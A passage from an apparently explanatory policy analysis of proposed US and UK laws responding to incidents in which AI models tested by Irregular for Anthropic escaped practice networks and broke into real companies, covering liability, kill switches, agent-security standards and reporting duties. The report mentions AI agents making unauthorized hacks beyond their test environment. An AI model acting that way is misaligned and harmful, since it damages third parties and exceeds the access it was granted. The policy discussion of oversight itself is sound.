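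Irregular could escape a charge that its customer, Anthropic, had to answer, even though Irregular made the most direct mistake. It ran the tests on its own network, so it could count as an operator. But the charge requires an operator to know what its agent will do, and Irregular's carelessness about the open connection would not be enough.

Murphy said that executives could go to prison. That is a severe penalty for something a company only "should have known", and criminal law usually requires more than that. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the case for changing the law at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He said that present law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for an agent's conduct, especially for computer crimes that no human intended.

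Two other proposals concern only civil claims. Wu (2026) reported in October, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule has a similar purpose. Trahan could combine the CLAIM Act with her FRONTIER Act, which otherwise seems to offer victims little. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework the same day, but for "catastrophic" risks.

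Hawley introduced the older AI LEAD Act with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley). That would settle one dispute about product liability, but it would not obviously help against a developer that had never sold the model, and the bill was written mostly with consumers in mind.

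### Off switches and technical standards

Several lawmakers reacted to the hacks with narrower bills. Representative Ted Lieu said on 6 August that models' "unauthorized hacks of other companies" made it urgent to pass his AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Anyone could already have ended Irregular's test runs, but nobody knew there was a reason to. The AI Security Institute did not need a new law to stop all its tests within about an hour of noticing a problem.

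The Stop Rogue AI Act is more relevant. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish standards and best practices for securing AI agents. The agency's guidance is usually voluntary, but it would give judges and auditors an official standard for assessing an evaluator's precautions.

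California state senators introduced a package of AI bills on 7 December. The bills would temporarily ban AI that improves itself, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The ban would not have affected Irregular's tests, because the models were attacking practice networks, not building better models. A shutdown plan has the same weakness as Lieu's switch. The safety standards could help if they covered how developers and their contractors test unreleased models.

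### Britain's preference for international principles

The British government has not promised an AI law. In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated bill, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Burnham set out those principles on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

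Starting with international principles makes sense because a model can attack a company in any country, and a British statute would have little effect on Irregular or its American customers. But principles would not give an affected company anyone to sue, and Burnham would still need Parliament to turn a promise to disclose incidents into a legal duty. They also would not settle whether Britain should create an offence of recklessly releasing a system that causes harm online, as Mishcon de Reya has asked. Parliament could create that offence by amending the Computer Misuse Act, whatever the G20 decides.

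### Objections to new laws

#### Try existing law first

Lawmakers and legal experts disagree about whether a new law is needed. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the CFAA, the Federal Trade Commission's rules or new legislation. Those who would wait can point out that negligence law already fits the Irregular cases fairly well. A few court decisions might clear up most of the uncertainty, and a law written around the tests of 2026 could soon be out of date.

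Courts can decide only the cases that people bring, and no affected company appears to have sued over Irregular's tests. Waiting for a ruling could take years and produce none. Even a series of damages awards would not create a duty to report.

#### Less testing and less disclosure

Making developers pay whenever a test goes wrong might lead them to run fewer tests, but the cost would be tiny at the current rate of break-ins. If each of the six break-ins in Anthropic's 141,006 runs had cost its victim a hypothetical $100,000, full compensation would have added about $4 to the cost of a run. Legal fees would increase that, and one very damaging accident could increase it enormously. But a few dollars per run would deter only a company with little interest in the results of its safety tests. Liability is a greater threat to small nonprofit evaluators, which is a reason to place it on developers,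 as the SAFE AI Act apparently would.

The Hawley–Murphy bill creates a different problem by giving developers that never measure their models' hacking skill an advantage over those that do, because only developers that haven't measured it can try to deny knowing about it. The words "should have known" reduce this advantage but don't remove it.

A better-founded worry is that stricter liability could discourage disclosure. Each incident a developer found in its old records would cost it money, so a developer less scrupulous than Anthropic might choose not to search. Liability therefore works badly unless the law also requires developers to look for incidents and report them. The SAFE AI Act would at least combine liability with a duty to report.

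Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of a software company, says that Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, urged agencies to encourage reporting by limiting regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Relief from government fines could well lead to more reports, and it should not harm victims as long as it does not also protect the developer from their claims.

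#### Losing ground to China

Opponents of regulation also fear that it would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued before the hacks that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Trump supports guardrails on the condition that the United States does not fall far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

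The concern about falling behind a rival country is stronger for some rules than for others. Approval for every release could delay a model by weeks or months. The SAFE AI Act would go further and let CAISI limit how fast models' capabilities grow, which is a real disadvantage if a rival country accepts no such limit. Checking that a test network is closed might take an engineer a day, and reporting a break-in takes a few hours, so neither would decide a race between countries. If the lawyer You Yunting is right, Chinese law already holds the operator of an AI service responsible for security regardless of intent, so operators there face liability too.

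### Could any of the bills pass?

All of the proposed laws have little time left in the present Congress. Bills expire if they have not passed when it ends in early January, and their sponsors must start again. The House has been slow even with less controversial measures. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

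The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills with support from both parties, although Maloy is its only Republican backer. It is the furthest from becoming law because its sponsors have released only a discussion draft, which Targeted News Service dates to 2 December. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

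The FRONTIER Act has lost the broad support it had at first. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) listed three sponsors from each party in July. Obernolte, the leading Republican among them, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Schiff's MONITOR Act has no Republican support. But Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles new models, so the White House might find it harder to reject on principle.

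Some Republican leaders have been working on other plans. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would have given AI companies a duty of care but overridden state AI laws. That could have left a hacked company worse off if it lost the help of California's AB 316. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) judged in October that a bill from John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was far from a deal. They also reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much of AI policy, supported a kill switch.

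Democrats take control of both houses in January, which improves the chances of a strong bill. The public seems to favour one. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. People who want guardrails in general may still disagree about licences or prison sentences, so the poll is weak evidence of support for any particular bill.

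Trump is the biggest obstacle to passing these laws. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, which the Democrats do not have on their own. Many Republicans would have to move a long way to join them. Hawley's call to make companies liable put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

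Trump's administration has nonetheless been more active than his words suggest. Its task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If those auditors ask to see how a developer's contractors isolate their networks, they could check tests like Irregular's well before any of the bills takes effect.
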